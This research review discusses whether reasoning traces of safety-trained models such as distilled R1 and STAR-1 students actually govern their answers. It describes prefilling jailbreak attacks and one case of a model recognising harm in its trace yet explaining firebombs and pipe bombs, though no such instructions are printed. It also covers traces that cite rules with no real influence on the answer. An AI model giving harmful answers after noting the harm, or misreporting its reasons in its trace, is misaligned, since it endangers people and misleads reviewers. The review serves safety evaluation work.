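Even a trace that applies the right rule may not control the answer that follows. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes one way this happens inside the model. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at each token and estimates how likely the model is to refuse. In distilled R1 models, the estimate rose during the trace and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which mainly mark the end of the reasoning.

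The researchers trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse. But they also found a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, that made refusal less likely. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of successful attacks below 10%. These models can recognise a request as harmful in the trace and still give a harmful answer.

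In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often such splits are severe. They gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each and had two judges score every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. A trace or answer counts as unsafe if it scores 4 or more on any principle. A "leak" is an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer, and an "escape" is a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer. In one escape, the user asks for recipes that could exist in the game *Half-Life 2*. The model sorts ideas into categories such as medical and military items in its trace, then explains how to make real firebombs and pipe bombs in its answer.

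Both failures were rare. Leaks made up 0.02% to 3.05% of a model's outputs, and escapes 0.03% to 1.69%. The distilled 7B model had 0.84% leaks and 0.79% escapes. On a separate set of about 2,000 prompts, it gave 360 unsafe answers. If escapes were equally common there, only about 16 of those answers followed a safe trace, so most unsafe answers come after traces that are already unsafe.

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested students trained on STAR-1 and found much more disagreement between traces and answers. They count a trace as safe if, in at least one sentence, the model recognises the harm and refuses, stops or changes direction because of it, or if a classifier passes the whole trace. The disagreement rate is the share of outputs in which only the trace or only the answer is safe. They call such outputs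 deceptive, but the rate does not measure intent.

They used ordinary harmful prompts from SafeChain and StrongREJECT prompts with an attack called prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's trace. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training on STAR-1:

| Student and prompts | Safe answers | Traces that recognise the harm | Trace and answer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
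| 8B, ordinary | 79.8 → 80.8 | 56.6 → 59.6 | 15.0 → 13.8 |
| 8B, prefilled | 87.9 → 88.2 | 53.4 → 35.5 | 33.2 → 45.3 |
| 14B, ordinary | 64.0 → 67.0 | 33.8 → 42.6 | 20.2 → 28.8 |
| 14B, prefilled | 53.7 → 47.3 | 32.9 → 32.9 | 25.6 → 27.8 |

After training, the 8B student answered 88.2% of the prefilled prompts safely, but only 35.5% of its traces recognised the harm. In more than half of all cases, then, it answered safely without citing the harm as a reason to stop, so those refusals can't have depended on a rule that it applied in the trace.

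These rates are far higher than those in *Chain of Risk* largely because the thresholds differ. A trace that drifts towards helping without including any dangerous detail can fail Zhou and colleagues' test and still score below 4 on every principle in *Chain of Risk*. Zhou and colleagues' STAR-1 students also look weak. The 14B student gave safe answers to 67.0% of the ordinary prompts, far below the rate STAR-1's developers reported on their own tests. Zhou and colleagues may have trained it less thoroughly or graded it more strictly, and a properly trained student might be more consistent.

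They propose rewarding traces that recognise harm early, as well as rewarding safe answers. With this added reward, disagreement on the prefilled prompts fell to 14.7% in the 8B model. But rewarding the trace puts it under the kind of pressure that OpenAI warned about in its work on scheming.

Research outside safety also gives reason to doubt that traces report what influenced an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user prefers a certain option, and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Twelve open-weight models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of these cases. The measured rate also depends on the scoring method, since three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. The hint test looks for influences that a trace leaves out. A policy-cited trace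 might instead include a rule that had no influence on the answer, which this test would not detect.

### A deletion test for STAR-1

A deletion test on a pipeline like STAR-1's would begin with the generator. Researchers would choose requests that hinge on one rule, like the one about the nurse, along with some of STAR-1's own. R1 would answer each request many times under four versions of the policy:

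- the original policy
- the policy without the rule that R1 cited
- the policy without an unrelated rule of similar length
- the policy with the cited rule reversed

Everything else in the prompt would stay the same. Let *r* be the cited rule and *u* the unrelated one. The effect of the cited rule is

E = P(decline | π without u, x) − P(decline | π without r, x).

Suppose R1 declines to find the nurse's address in 19 of 20 attempts when the unrelated rule is deleted and in 17 of 20 when the cited rule is deleted. Then E is 0.10, so the cited rule made a difference in about one attempt in ten, even though R1's traces might cite it in all 20 attempts under the original policy. The researchers should also read the traces R1 writes after the cited rule is deleted, to see whether it cites nothing, finds another rule or invents the missing one.

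The student needs a different test because its prompt contains no policy to edit. Researchers could train two students on traces for the same requests, written under policies that differ in one rule. One policy might forbid giving out any address, while the other allows the published address of a business. If the student trained under the looser policy gives a piano teacher's published studio address and the other student declines, they have learned the rule from the traces. If both decline and cite the privacy policy, they have learned little more than to be cautious.

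Pathmanathan and Huang came close to running both tests. To make their training data, they used distilled R1 models to answer requests from STAR-1's pool, once with all the policies and once without the relevant one. They also trained separate student models on traces written with and without particular policies. But they report how often the traces discuss each policy, not how often removing a policy turned a refusal into an answer. Grading the pairs of answers they already have would complete most of the generator test. The result would still understate how much a generator relies on its policies as a whole, since a model that loses one policy can base its refusal on another.

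### Could repeating a rule be enough?

A developer might reply that none of this matters if the students behave well, because a student still learns to connect a certain kind of request with a certain rule and response, however the generator reached its decision.

*LPG* offers some support. To make their training data, Li, Zhao and Xiao gave a larger model the correct verdict and the violated rules, then had it write reasoning to justify them, so the reasoning can't have influenced the verdict. Yet a guardrail model trained to write out this kind of reasoning scored 73.1% on the modified DynaBench, compared with 68.1% for one trained on the same cases without reasoning. A version that compressed the reasoning into ten internal steps, with no readable text, scored 72.2%. Justifications written after the fact can therefore help a model, at least when it is given the rules.

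*PolicyShiftGuard* reports a contrary result. In the first stage of training, the 7B model that learned to give only a verdict had an average policy shift score of 70, while the one that also learned to write out its reasoning scored 51. Written reasoning had helped the untrained Qwen3.5 models on the same benchmark, so the lower score may come from what the training examples taught. Judging images also differs from answering requests, and neither study tested a student that has to recall its rules from memory.

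A more direct experiment would add a third student to the STAR-1 comparison proposed earlier between traces with and without cited rules. This student would train on the original requests and answers, but its traces would cite the wrong rule, such as the one on academic discussion for a plain request to insult somebody. If it resisted jailbreaks as well as the student with the right rules and refused the same share of harmless requests, the content of the citations would have no effect on either result. If it did worse only on requests that fall under an exception, citing the right rule would matter for the cases that detailed policies are supposed to help with.

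The reply also fails when people rely on the citations themselves. A reviewer asking why the model refused to discuss the celebrity's addiction would have blamed the self-harm policy after reading the trace. But rewriting that policy might have changed nothing, since the model answered the question with the policy still in force.
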